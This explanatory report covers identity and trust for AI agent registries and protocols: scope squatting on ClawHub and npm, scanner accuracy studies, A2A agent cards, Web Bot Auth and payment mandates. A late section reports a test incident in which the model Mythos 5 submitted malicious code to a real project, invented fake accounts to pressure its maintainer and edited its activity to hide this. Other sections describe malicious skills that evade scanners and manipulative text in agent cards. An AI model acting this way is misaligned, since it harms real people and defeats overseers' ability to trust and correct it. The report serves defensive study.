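npm calls a publisher's namespace a scope and writes it with an @ sign, as in @acme/mail. Only members of the organisation that registered a scope can publish under it, as HEAL Security notes. But npm gives out scopes on a first-come, first-served basis without checking trademarks, according to SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting*. The scope "@acme" therefore belongs to whoever registered it first, and a stranger can register a plausible variant based on the company's domain or one of its products.

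ClawHub uses the same format for plugins, which are packages that extend an agent. In June 2026 the security firm Manifold Security found that 23 plugins under @openclaw and @clawhub, the registry's own official scopes, belonged to unrelated accounts. ClawHub's ownership check had failed to protect those scopes. People call this "scope squatting", but they use the same term for lookalike scopes on npm, where the ownership check works and the squatter picks a different name.

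Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June. By 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and added a formal process for disputing names. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that Manifold found no outright malicious code in the versions it reviewed. A malware scan of the existing versions would therefore have found nothing. The danger was that users would trust the plugins because of the scope, and that any of the owners could have added something harmful in an update.

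Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that ClawHub hadn't reserved the official scopes for every package already published. An apparently older copy of OpenClaw's publishing guide contains the rule that a plugin's scope must match its owner, but doesn't mention the dispute process. So the rule probably existed before Manifold's report, and ClawHub hadn't applied it to some of its older packages. A registry that tightens its naming rules also has to check the names it has already given out.

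Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub rejects a plugin named @openclaw/something unless the uploader can publish as @openclaw. An owner can transfer a scoped plugin only to the publisher that matches its scope. These rules protect a name once the right organisation holds it. But any signed-in user can create an organisation account under a free name, so the scope "@acme" on ClawHub shows only that the uploader has access to an account called acme. ClawHub doesn't mark such accounts as official at creation.

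Skills follow a different rule, which lets several publishers use the same skill name. ClawHub identifies a skill by its publisher and name, but OpenClaw still supports requests that give only the name, so that older software keeps working. If two publishers each have a skill called "email", an agent that leaves out the publisher depends on the registry to choose between them.

### Reserved and deleted names

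ClawHub's staff can reserve a name for its rightful owner before the owner has published anything. For a plugin, the registry creates a private placeholder that only that owner can later fill. This would help a company like Postmark, which had a well-known product but no package on npm. But the company or the staff would have to think of the name before an impersonator does, and there are many plausible names.

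ClawHub also reserves some topic labels, such as "official", "verified", "trusted" and "staff-pick". Publishers can't use them on a skill, even with different capitals or spacing. The documented list applies to topics, so a skill description that implies official status falls under the general ban on misleading users in OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*. Someone has to notice the violation and enforce that ban.

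When an owner deletes a skill on ClawHub, the registry holds its name for 30 days, after which another publisher can claim it. GitHub holds the names of deleted accounts for 90 days, and in September 2025 Hugging Face let anyone register a deleted publisher name. Old references can outlast both holds. Someone who uses a skill once a quarter might not notice its deletion within 30 days.

The 30-day limit doesn't apply when moderators hide a skill or remove it for security reasons. npm similarly replaces malware with placeholders. These rules stop attackers from registering known malicious names again, but leave open the names that honest developers give up when they delete their work. Those names are arguably more useful to an impostor, because people may still trust and refer to them.

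Permanently retiring names would solve this problem. On a registry with one-part names, this has a real drawback because nobody else can use a retired name. The drawback is much smaller with two-part names. If a registry never reissued "alice/mail", other developers could still publish a mail tool under their own names. Retirement would mainly affect people who wanted the account name "alice", and they could choose another.

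On ClawHub, renaming a skill is less risky than deleting it because the old name stays as a redirect to the new one. If ClawHub hosts the skill's files itself, the redirect doesn't depend on an outside account.

### Disputes, reports and new accounts

A project that finds a stranger using its name may have trouble getting it back. GitHub requires a trademark complaint, which is no help to most volunteer projects. GitHub also forbids holding inactive account names for future use. This rule is meant to stop squatters, but it also prohibits the simplest defence, registering obvious lookalike names and leaving the accounts empty.

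ClawHub accepts a wider range of evidence. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, a claimant can cite a GitHub project's history, control of a domain, official documentation or ownership of the same name on another package registry. Staff can then transfer, rename or hide the disputed item, or decline the claim. They also consider how people already use the name, so the earlier project doesn't automatically win. Accepting this range of evidence is fairer to small projects than a trademark rule, but the process relies on staff judgement, and the guide sets no deadline for a decision.

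Accepting another registry's records as evidence saves work but can spread mistakes. Someone who registered a company's name as an npm scope before the company did could cite that scope in a claim on ClawHub. A careful reviewer would look for evidence that the squatter couldn't have created, such as a page on the company's website that names the account.

Urgent cases go through a separate reporting system. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists impersonation and bad-faith registration among the things users can report, and moderators can hide listings or ban accounts. npm was less strict when Neupane and colleagues reported confusing package names to it, because its terms didn't forbid them. Reports about OpenClaw plugins go to a moderation queue and don't automatically hide anything. Automatic hiding would be faster, but it would let a competitor take down a genuine tool by reporting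 it.

ClawHub also requires publishers to have a GitHub account above a minimum age. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* doesn't give that age, but an error message quoted in a user's guide on ClawHub puts it at 14 days. The rule slows a banned publisher's return under a new name, unless they have prepared spare accounts. It would have made little difference to the developer behind postmark-mcp, who already had an established account. The Paperclip attacker, who left copied skills unchanged for days before adding malware, might have been willing to wait for a new account to qualify.

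### What a badge covers

Many registries put a mark beside publishers or items they have checked. Docker says its staff manually review each publisher that gets its Verified Publisher badge to confirm that they are who they claim to be. The badge covers everything the publisher releases on Docker Hub, including MCP servers and models. Manual review is one of the few checks that could catch an impostor with a lookalike domain, because a reviewer can ask whether the applicant is really the company it resembles.

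A badge is harder to use without an explanation of what it means. Hugging Face's organisation page *OpenClaw* shows the word "Verified" beside the project's web address. A visitor could take this to mean that Hugging Face has verified the domain, the organisation or its models, which are very different claims. In the Vertex AI case, Google's "verified" mark meant only that a model worked on its service.

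ClawHub has separate marks for official publishers and official packages. Only OpenClaw's own organisation and the personal accounts of its current members can publish plugins to the official channel. If Acme published a genuine plugin for its own product, it would not be in that channel, and an agent told to install only official plugins would reject it even if the user had asked for it by name.

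The word "verify" can mislead too. ClawHub's command for verifying skills reports success if the chosen version has a generated information card, isn't blocked as malware and has a clean security verdict. The result includes the publisher's name, but the command doesn't check whether that publisher is the right one. An agent that looked only for the success value would accept an impostor's skill that met these conditions.

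| Mark or rule | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| npm scope | The uploader belongs to the organisation that registered the scope | Whether that is the organisation the name suggests |
| ClawHub plugin scope | The uploader can publish as the matching account | Whether that account belongs to the company it is named after |
| GitHub Marketplace badge | The publisher controls a domain and requires two-factor authentication | Whether the domain is the one the user expects |
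| Docker Verified Publisher | Docker's staff checked the publisher's identity | Whether a particular release is safe |
| ClawHub "Pass" | The audit found no visible issue above low risk | Who the publisher really is |

### Scanners that rarely agree

Registries check contents mainly by automated scanning. Besides VirusTotal, ClawHub has used its own system, ClawScan, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model to judge a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. Koc and colleagues compared SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a static scanner on the 67,453 skills in their ClawHub snapshot of 31 May 2026. The static scanner looks for risky patterns without running anything.

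The three scanners mostly flagged different skills. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, only slightly more than chance would produce. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

One reason VirusTotal and SkillSpector flag different skills is that VirusTotal recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector warns about instructions that give an agent a lot of power, whether or not anyone intends harm. ClawScan combines the scanners' results with other information to give each skill a final verdict. It labelled 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged about three quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan labelled suspicious.

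These figures can't show which scanner was right. ClawScan read the scanners' results before giving its verdicts, so some agreement with them was built in. Also, a language model produced nearly all the verdicts. Koc and colleagues, who all work for the makers of ClawHub or SkillSpector, acknowledge both problems and plan a later version with human labels.

ClawScan labelled 38% of the skills suspicious. That is far too many to block, and users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them. It labelled 0.3% malicious, which is close to the rates that other researchers confirmed by hand, although they might have picked different skills.

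### False alarms and misses

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. They started with 61,990 skills that had results from a static scanner, a language-model scanner and VirusTotal. They kept the 276 whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy from March, and sampled 180 of these. Without seeing the scanners' results, two reviewers independently decided whether each skill raised a definite concern that called for human review, then discussed their disagreements.

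| Scanner | Flags that reviewers agreed with | Concerning skills it flagged | Acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The language-model scanner found the most skills of concern but also raised the most false alarms. The static scanner raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly four fifths of the skills of concern. Requiring skills to pass all three scanners would still have let some through, because the reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

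The percentages apply to the pool of 276, not to ClawHub as a whole, and the sample leaves wide margins of error. The reviewers also counted much more than malware, including risks to privacy and money. The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool met their standard. At the same rate of false alarms, a much larger share of flags would be wrong for something rarer, such as deliberate theft.

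There is no good public measurement of false alarms on official skills. Such a measurement would be useful because genuine company tools often need passwords, network access and permission to run commands, which malicious tools also request. One small example of the problem is a skill for using ClawHub, listed on skills.sh under the name openclaw. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawdhub* (2026) labeled the skill "remote code execution" but rated it safe because its purpose is to download and install other skills. A scanner that blocked every skill with that label would have blocked this one by mistake.

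ClawHub similarly checks mainly whether a release's name, description, requested powers and contents fit together, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. It reports how much power a release has separately from whether users should worry about it, so a powerful tool can still pass. This should reduce false alarms on legitimate tools.

Judging powerful tools by their purpose may also help impostors. An email tool from Acme has a good reason to ask for access to a user's Acme mailbox, and a stranger's copy of that tool seems to have the same reason. Whether the request is acceptable depends on who is making it, which a scan of the contents can't determine. A registry that took this approach would therefore need to check the publisher's identity as well, at least for tools that carry a company's name.

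Better scanners find malicious skills that existing ones miss. *MalSkills* describes a skill whose instructions call for a troubleshooting report, while its settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the report and a script sends everything to an outside server. Each part looks fairly ordinary alone. The paper's detector traces how data moves between a skill's files, and it outperformed five existing tools on 200 real skills.

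On that test, the detector wrongly flagged 5% of benign skills. At that rate, its later search of seven registries would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but it raised only 620 flags, so the benign skills in the test were probably harder to judge than most skills in public registries. This is encouraging for a registry that wants to use such a detector, although the search couldn't measure how many malicious skills the detector missed.

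### A pass applies to one version

ClawHub normally keeps a new release out of search and installation until its checks finish, and doesn't publish it if the checks fail repeatedly or time out. According to its documentation, pending checks don't block two download routes, an older one for whole packages and another for single files from them. The results apply to one exact version, so a publisher can't get a harmless version approved and then change its files without another scan. For skills that remain on GitHub, ClawHub gives the installing program the exact commit (a saved state of the project) and a content hash, so the program can fetch the files that ClawHub examined even if the project has changed since.

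A skill's version number doesn't cover the web pages that the skill tells an agent to read. A page can be harmless during the scan and contain different instructions a week later, without any change to the skill. Approving a skill is therefore different from approving everything it will later load, as AIR Security's June 2026 demonstration illustrates. Its fake skill passed the scanners and, by the company's count, reached about 26,000 agents.

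A registry can limit this by restricting what skills may load. ClawHub's rules forbid skills that download and run outside code, or always fetch the latest version of a remote program, without giving users a clear way to review the code. But many useful skills have to read pages that change, such as documentation or price lists, so banning all outside links would remove many legitimate tools. The host would have to treat what the agent reads on those pages as information, not as instructions from the approved skill.

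The scanners also change. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page now lists ClawScan's own analysis, SkillSpector and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. An apparently older copy of the page also lists VirusTotal. Two skills marked "Pass" may therefore have faced different tests if ClawHub scanned them months apart. The label would be more informative if it included the scan date and the scanners used, and a registry could rescan popular items whenever it adds a scanner.

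A registry can sometimes refuse what it can't inspect. Tencent's scanner has a flaw that prevents it from reading compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix. This inconveniences some publishers, but otherwise files the scanner hasn't examined would get a clean result.

### Reviewing before publication

Because scanners miss so much, a registry could have people review everything before it is published. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days between March and June 2026, or by about 350 a day. At that rate, spending 15 minutes on each review would take about 87 hours a day, which would require 11 full-time reviewers working seven days a week.

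In March, publishers created at least 26,229 skills, and reviewing them would have taken 26 reviewers. These estimates exclude updates, and about 41% of skills had more than one version. A registry with fewer reviewers would build up a queue. Delays also weaken security, because a developer who fixes a dangerous flaw needs to release the new version quickly.

A registry would have trouble identifying which skills matter most if it wanted to review only those. Xiong and Zhang searched for signs that a skill used powers such as running commands or reading credentials, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. They matched words and patterns, so they probably overcounted, but a rule that sent every powerful skill to a reviewer would still select too many to be of much use.

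Choosing which skills to review by popularity works better. The top 10% of skills, about 6,500, received 47% of all downloads, and one person spending 15 minutes on each could review them in roughly ten months of ordinary working days. But reviewers would reach a new impostor only after it had become popular, and attackers could avoid review by keeping their downloads just below the cutoff.

Registries could also leave some of the checking to users, but there is little sign of this on ClawHub, where about 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. A newcomer therefore usually can't learn anything from earlier users. Some of these skills may still have been examined, since most people who read a skill carefully don't leave either.

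Checking publishers instead of items seems the best use of limited staff time. A publisher needs one identity check, perhaps repeated each year, however many updates it releases. The registry could check only publishers who use a company or product name that someone else might own, and let everyone else publish under their own account name as before. A volunteer could still offer "alice/mail-for-acme" without proving anything. The owner of an account called "acme" would have to show a connection to the company. Reviewers would have to decide which names count as somebody's brand, but they already do that in disputes.

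Central control also carries risks, because a registry's operator can make mistakes or favour itself. OpenClaw runs ClawHub and publishes its own plugins there. Some short plugin names select OpenClaw's version, so a user has to give the full name to get a competitor's. This protects users from plugins that impersonate OpenClaw's, but it gives OpenClaw an advantage over other publishers. An outside appeals process would make such rules easier to trust.

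Outsiders also need access to the registry's contents to check its decisions. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible during their study, and that ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments. According to its current documentation, the registry offers signed-in users a bulk export of public skills. Researchers can scan current skills with this export, but they need old copies to see what a skill contained before its last update.

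### Catalogues that copy each other

Many catalogues take their entries from others instead of checking publishers themselves. ClawHub lets outside directories reuse its listings, but asks them to link to the original entries and leave out hidden or blocked skills. It also mirrors some entries from skills.sh, and its staff can feature them. The MCP Registry was intended from the start for other catalogues to build on.

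Copying can spread good information as well as errors. If the MCP Registry verifies that a server belongs to Acme's domain, every catalogue that keeps the full name benefits from the check. A catalogue that shortens "example.acme/mail" to "Acme Mail" drops "example.acme", the part that the registry verified. Users of that catalogue can't tell Acme's server from a stranger's server with the same display name.

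Removals reach other catalogues less reliably than new entries do. When ClawHub blocks a skill, a directory that has already copied the entry keeps listing it until it next checks ClawHub. If the directory also copied the files, users can still install them. Registries could publish a list of removed items with the reason for each, so that other catalogues and hosts could act on it automatically, much as they already fetch new listings.

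An agent may also mistake copies for independent confirmation. Three catalogues listing the same skill under the same publisher name look like stronger evidence than one, but two of them may have copied the third. Catalogues can also copy download counts and audit results from one another. To get independent confirmation, the agent would have to find out which catalogue made the original check, or consult a source outside all of them, such as the company's own website.

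## How agents identify themselves to other agents and services

Agents also exchange messages with unfamiliar agents, which may not have been checked by any registry. Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a room at the Hotel Bellevue, whose website is bellevue.example. Her agent finds another agent that claims to represent the hotel, offers a room for €140 and asks for a deposit.

### What each side may need to know

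The traveller's agent may need to check which software it is dealing with, since some models make up prices more often than others. It may also need to check who operates that software, which could be a booking company instead of the hotel. Whom the other agent represents matters more for a booking, because only the hotel or someone it has authorised can promise one of its rooms. Even the hotel's real agent may not be allowed to take deposits or waive a cancellation fee.

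The hotel has similar questions about the traveller's agent, but how much it needs to know depends on the request. It can quote a price to almost anyone. Before it holds a room, it needs evidence that a customer has agreed to pay, but it still doesn't need to know which model wrote the message.

Proving one of these facts often does not prove the others. The hotel could switch to a different model without affecting any guest. A former contractor could keep running the same software after the hotel ended the contract, and the software would be genuine but no longer authorized to sell rooms.

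### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. Each agent publishes an agent card that gives its name, abilities, address and login requirements. The card is normally at a fixed path on the agent's web domain.

Whoever publishes an agent card writes everything in it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes the field for the organisation behind the agent optional. Publishers who include it must give an organisation's name and a web address, but they can enter the name of an organisation they have no connection to.

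Signatures on cards are optional too. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how they work. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes and adds the signature to the card, along with the key's name and the address of a list of public keys. The traveller's agent rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the key from that list.

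Checking the signature can expose a copy of the hotel's card that changes only the address for messages, an attack that Ghumare cites from the security company Palo Alto Networks. As with signed packages, this works only if the traveller's agent insists on a signature from the hotel's own key. An impostor's card gives the address of the impostor's own key list, so a careless client would fetch those keys and find that the signature matched. API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, therefore advises operators to decide separately which signers they accept and where to get the keys.

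The trust anchor is usually a web domain. If the traveller's agent downloads the card directly from bellevue.example over an encrypted connection, the site's web certificate already ties the card to that domain, so a signature checked with a key from the same domain adds little. The signature is more useful when the card arrives through a catalogue or a stored copy, where someone else could have altered it. Neither the certificate nor the signature helps if the agent has gone to a lookalike domain.

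The safety of the signing key also depends on how the server uses it. AG2, a framework for building agents, signs a card again whenever the server adapts it for a particular request, because the adapted card would otherwise fail the signature check. The running server therefore needs access to the key, so an intruder on the server might be able to sign a false card.

The A2A specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and its Python and JavaScript toolkits include functions for signing and checking cards, but developers still have to use them. Even on a correctly signed card, the agent's abilities are self-declared, since the protocol describes them only with names, tags and examples. A card's text, like a tool description, could also contain instructions meant to manipulate the model that reads it.

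### Directories of agents

The traveller's agent has to find the hotel's card before checking it. According to Ghumare, A2A had no standard registry as of August 2026. Clients either look at the fixed address on a domain they already know or search a catalogue of their choice. The AGNTCY directory, with its optional Sigstore signatures, is one design for such a catalogue.

The Agent Name Service, which Ken Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is modelled on the Domain Name System, which turns web names into addresses. An agent's name includes its provider, ability and version. To register an agent, the provider applies to a registration authority, which checks the provider's identity. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the agent's name to a public key, and the service's directory stores the name and certificate.

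When the traveller's agent looks up the name, the directory returns a signed record with the agent's address and certificate. The traveller's agent checks the directory's signature, confirms that an accepted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it, then has the other agent prove that it holds the matching private key. The trust anchors are the directory's key and the certificate authority's root key, so the result is only as reliable as the identity check at registration.

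A company called Bellevue Hotel Bookings could pass that check honestly. The directory would give its correct name, but the traveller's agent would still need to know whether the hotel had authorised the company to sell rooms. The ability stated in the agent's name is also the provider's own description, even though it appears in a signed record.

The proposal was submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In late 2025 the domain registrar GoDaddy opened a service based on it that ties agents' names to web domains. A hotel can then reuse a name its guests already know, though the service doesn't stop lookalike domains.

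### Signed requests to websites

Many hotels have a website but no agent, so the traveller's agent may visit the site instead. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet addresses and by a line of text giving the visitor's name. But addresses change, several customers of a cloud service can share one, and any program can send any name.

Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a signature. The company that operates the traveller's agent publishes its public keys on its own domain. For each request, the agent signs details such as the domain it is visiting, the time and an expiry time, and adds a pointer to the keys. The hotel's website fetches the right key and checks the signature, the expiry time and that the request was meant for its domain. The domain check stops someone from reusing a copied request on another site. The signature covers only the parts of the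 request that the signer lists, so a site has to check that the list includes every part it relies on.

The trust anchor is the operator's domain and any list of operators the website admits. The website still needs a policy for unknown operators.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, promoted the scheme in 2025, and an IETF working group took it up. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the early users. The underlying method for signing web requests has been an IETF standard since 2024, but the rules for applying it to agents were still drafts when these companies adopted them.

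A valid signature from OpenAI would show that the request came through OpenAI's service. It wouldn't identify the traveller or show that she wanted a room, and the model and its purpose would still be self-declared. Because OpenAI's customers can share the same signing keys, the hotel also couldn't use the signature to tell one guest from another.

### Proof that the traveller agreed

To accept a payment, the hotel needs evidence about the traveller herself. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, this evidence is a mandate, a signed record of what the user has approved.

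If the traveller is present for the purchase, the hotel's side signs an offer with the room, dates and price. Her agent displays the offer on a screen that the agent can't alter, and she approves it with a key stored on her device. The hotel and the payment company then check that her signature is valid, that the offer she approved matches the one being charged, and that it hasn't expired. If she won't be present, she signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy anything within them.

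The trust anchors are the user's device key and the bank or wallet company that vouches for it. The design also needs a way to decide which merchants, wallets and agents may take part, and early versions rely on lists that participants maintain by hand. In September 2026, Ghumare described payment, which Google Cloud and PayPal were working on, as a separate layer beside A2A. An agent can therefore support A2A without being able to handle a mandate.

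Limits signed in advance still leave a lot to the agent's judgement. The traveller might approve "a quiet room near the station for up to €200", but her signature can't establish whether a room is quiet. If her agent took the limit as approval for unexpected fees, as some agents did in Wu and colleagues' scam test, the mandate would make it look as if she had authorised the payment. A valid mandate also doesn't show that the seller is the real Hotel Bellevue, so she could give an impostor valid proof that she meant to pay.

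Permission is harder to trace when agents pass work on. An A2A agent that needs a credential or a human decision can pause the task and explain what it needs. If the traveller's agent can't supply it, that agent can pass the request up to whoever gave it the task. Ghumare notes that every agent in the chain could read a credential sent through it, so credentials should travel by a separate route. Pausing a task doesn't grant permission, and approval for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones.

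| Scheme | Which software | Who operates it | For whom it acts | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | Self-declared | Holder of a key, usually tied to a domain | Clear only if the domain belongs to the hotel | Self-declared |
| Agent Name Service | Self-declared | Provider checked at registration | Clear only if the hotel is the provider | Self-declared |
| Web Bot Auth | Self-declared | Owner of the domain that publishes the keys | Not covered | Not covered |
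| Payment mandate | Not covered | Depends on the lists of participants | Holder of the user's key | The approved purchase or limits |

### Threats worked out from the designs

There is little evidence on how well such schemes stop impostors. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. It identifies twelve risks from the protocols' designs and rates how likely and how harmful each one is. The ratings are reasoned opinions and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

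The comparison is still useful because the protocols are based on different assumptions about identity. The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers, which are names tied to keys that the owner controls without a central issuer. The traveller's agent could use one to recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but it would need other evidence that the agent belonged to the hotel. Agora lets agents agree on a message format as they communicate. It is designed for agents that cooperate and does not explicitly address how one might attack another.

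Anbiaee and colleagues ran one experiment, on MCP. They measured how often a host that was connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong provider under different rules for choosing among them. The experiment extends Li and Gao's finding about duplicate tool names, but it doesn't show how often an agent would accept a false card.

Combining protocols can also leave gaps in identity checks. The traveller's agent might verify the hotel's card through A2A and then connect through MCP to a booking tool that the hotel's agent recommends. The check on the card doesn't establish who runs the tool. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) includes this kind of confusion between protocols among 23 threats. None of the three test suites reviewed in the paper covered it, and only one covered server impersonation. The paper calculates that its own design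 would in theory cover 91% of the threats, but the design was not tested against attackers.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, found a similar gap for slow attacks. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and how quickly the threat develops. Some papers fitted several categories, and only nine of the resulting 144 classifications concerned slow-developing threats in groups of agents, their wider ecosystems or their governance. One person did all the sorting, so the exact number is uncertain. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tested threats that build up over several sessions, such as an agent that deals honestly for weeks before it cheats.

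### What standards bodies had published

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper is about how organisations could apply existing login and access standards to their agents. It invites comments and sets no requirements. It focuses on agents inside organisations, so it is more useful to a hotel chain managing its own agents than to a traveller's agent contacting the chain.

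The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used sign-in standard. In an October 2025 white paper, it concluded that existing standards work reasonably well within one organisation but leave gaps when agents cross between organisations or pass their authority to other agents, both of which happen in the hotel example.

The IETF's work is more technical, but much of it is at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft is not a standard until the organisation approves it. A vendor that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may therefore be describing a proposal that few others have adopted.

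### How outsiders could speak as Moltbook's agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Each agent posted with an API key, a secret string that the site accepted from anyone who presented it. At the end of the month, the news site 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database had exposed these keys. The security firm Wiz reported that about 1.5 million keys were exposed.

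Anyone who copied a key could post as the agent it belonged to, without access to its model or its owner's computer. Other agents would have seen that agent's usual name and posting history. Signed requests would have reduced the danger, because the site would have needed to store only public keys, which can't be used to post. Signing would not have protected an agent whose private key was also in the exposed database.

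Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of nearly 90 agents per owner, so posts from many agents that seemed to agree could all have reflected one person's opinion. Moltbook also had no reliable way to check that a post came from an AI.

### Invented supporters in a government test

In July 2026 an AI model created this kind of false agreement to influence a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

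In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The accounts were meant to look like separate people, but one model controlled all of them. Signing their messages would have shown only that each account had a key, and a model can create keys as easily as accounts. An agent that claimed to represent the Hotel Bellevue could gather endorsements in the same way. The traveller's agent could count several endorsements as independent evidence only if it knew that they came from different parties.

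Agents in the test also shared accounts. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and followed them. An account's history could therefore combine the work of several agents, so it was not a record of how any one of them behaved.

AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often decided the maintainer it was targeting was a simulated character. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file was no evidence either way.

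The researchers then replayed the run with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its progress to include increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

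So better proof of the maintainer's identity probably wouldn't have stopped the model. Identity schemes rely on an agent to use what it learns about the other party, and in these replays Mythos 5 often didn't. The incident happened in an unusually permissive test on a hard task, so these figures don't predict how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use.

### The objection to identifying every agent

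Requiring every agent to carry a permanent identity tied to a person or company could expose invented supporters. The main objection is that this would also create a record of what people do through their agents. A traveller might have her agent compare prices at twenty hotels, then look for a clinic and a divorce lawyer. If the agent presented the same identifier everywhere, those businesses or their shared service providers could combine their records. A hotel might also raise its price for someone whose agent had come back three times.

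Universal identification would also give a lot of power to whoever issued the identities. An issuer could charge for identities or refuse them to people it disliked, and websites might admit only agents from a few large companies. This would particularly disadvantage people who run agents on home computers.

Supporters of identification can point out that Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise the company that operates an agent without learning who is using it. This works well for a large service with millions of customers, although they still have to trust the operator, which can see all their requests. Someone who runs an agent on her home computer is both its operator and its user, so a signature under her own domain would identify her on every visit.

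A second answer is to reveal only the details that a request requires. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a February draft, describes an agent card that allows this. The issuer signs hashes of the details rather than the details themselves. The agent chooses which details to reveal, and the receiver hashes them and compares the results with the signed values. The agent also uses its own key to prove that the card belongs to it. The traveller's agent could show that it had permission to book hotels without revealing its other permissions.

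Hotels can still track an agent that hides details if it uses the same card and key at each one, because they can compare the issuer's signature or the key. The agent could avoid this by getting many cards, each with a different key, and using each one once. The issuer would have to do more work and would still know whose cards they were.

With anonymous tokens, an issuer checks that someone is entitled to, say, ten tokens a day and signs them without seeing their final form. The issuer therefore can't recognise the tokens when a website later checks with it that they are valid. A forum could use them to limit how many accounts one person creates without learning anyone's name. But people could sell their tokens, and the issuer would still need a way to tell one applicant from another. A hotel that accepted only a token would also not know whom to bill if a guest damaged a room.

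The privacy objection is much weaker for the hotel's agent. A hotel already has a public name, an address and usually a website, so requiring its agent to prove a connection to them reveals very little. The traveller has far more to lose from being identified, and the hotel doesn't need to know who she is for most of her agent's enquiries.

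## How an agent should decide whether a counterparty is authentic

Before an agent installs a tool or pays a hotel deposit, it has to decide whether the counterparty is authentic, using signatures, registry records and agent cards. Seven steps, taken in order, cover most cases for tools, models and other agents.

### Seven steps from a request to a decision

If a user asks her agent to "connect my Acme mailbox", the agent first has to establish whether she means Acme's own tool or any tool that works with Acme. A volunteer's port would satisfy only the second request. If her words fit both and the tool would read private mail, the agent should ask her which she means. The host then stores her answer for later checks to compare against.

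Next, the agent has to reach that party from a trust anchor. In a company, the anchor would normally be a list of approved tools. For a private user, it could be the web domain where she already logs in to Acme. The agent opens that site and follows its link to the tool. A search result is a bad starting point because anyone can write a page that ranks well for "Acme email tool", and the agent could check a stranger's listing against the same stranger's website. If Acme's site mentions no such tool, the agent should tell the user so instead of installing the nearest match. In September 2025, for example, a user looking for Postmark's server on npm needed to be told that Postmark had not published one there.

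The host then compares the publisher or signing identity given at the anchor with that of the item it is about to install. The match must be exact and include the registry, the namespace and, if there is one, the permanent account number. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), some systems automatically look up a bare tool name in public registries or among local programs. The same name can then lead to different code.

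Once the identity matches, the host pins what the user approved by recording the version, content hash, publisher and tool descriptions. Docker's catalogue of MCP servers ties each server to one exact commit of its source code and copies the commit's identifier into the packaged server, so customers can check which source it came from. The host can't hash a remote server's program, so it can pin only the domain, the key and the list of tools.

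The host should also grant only the access the task needs. A tool that drafts replies has to read one mailbox, but it doesn't need to send mail or open other files.

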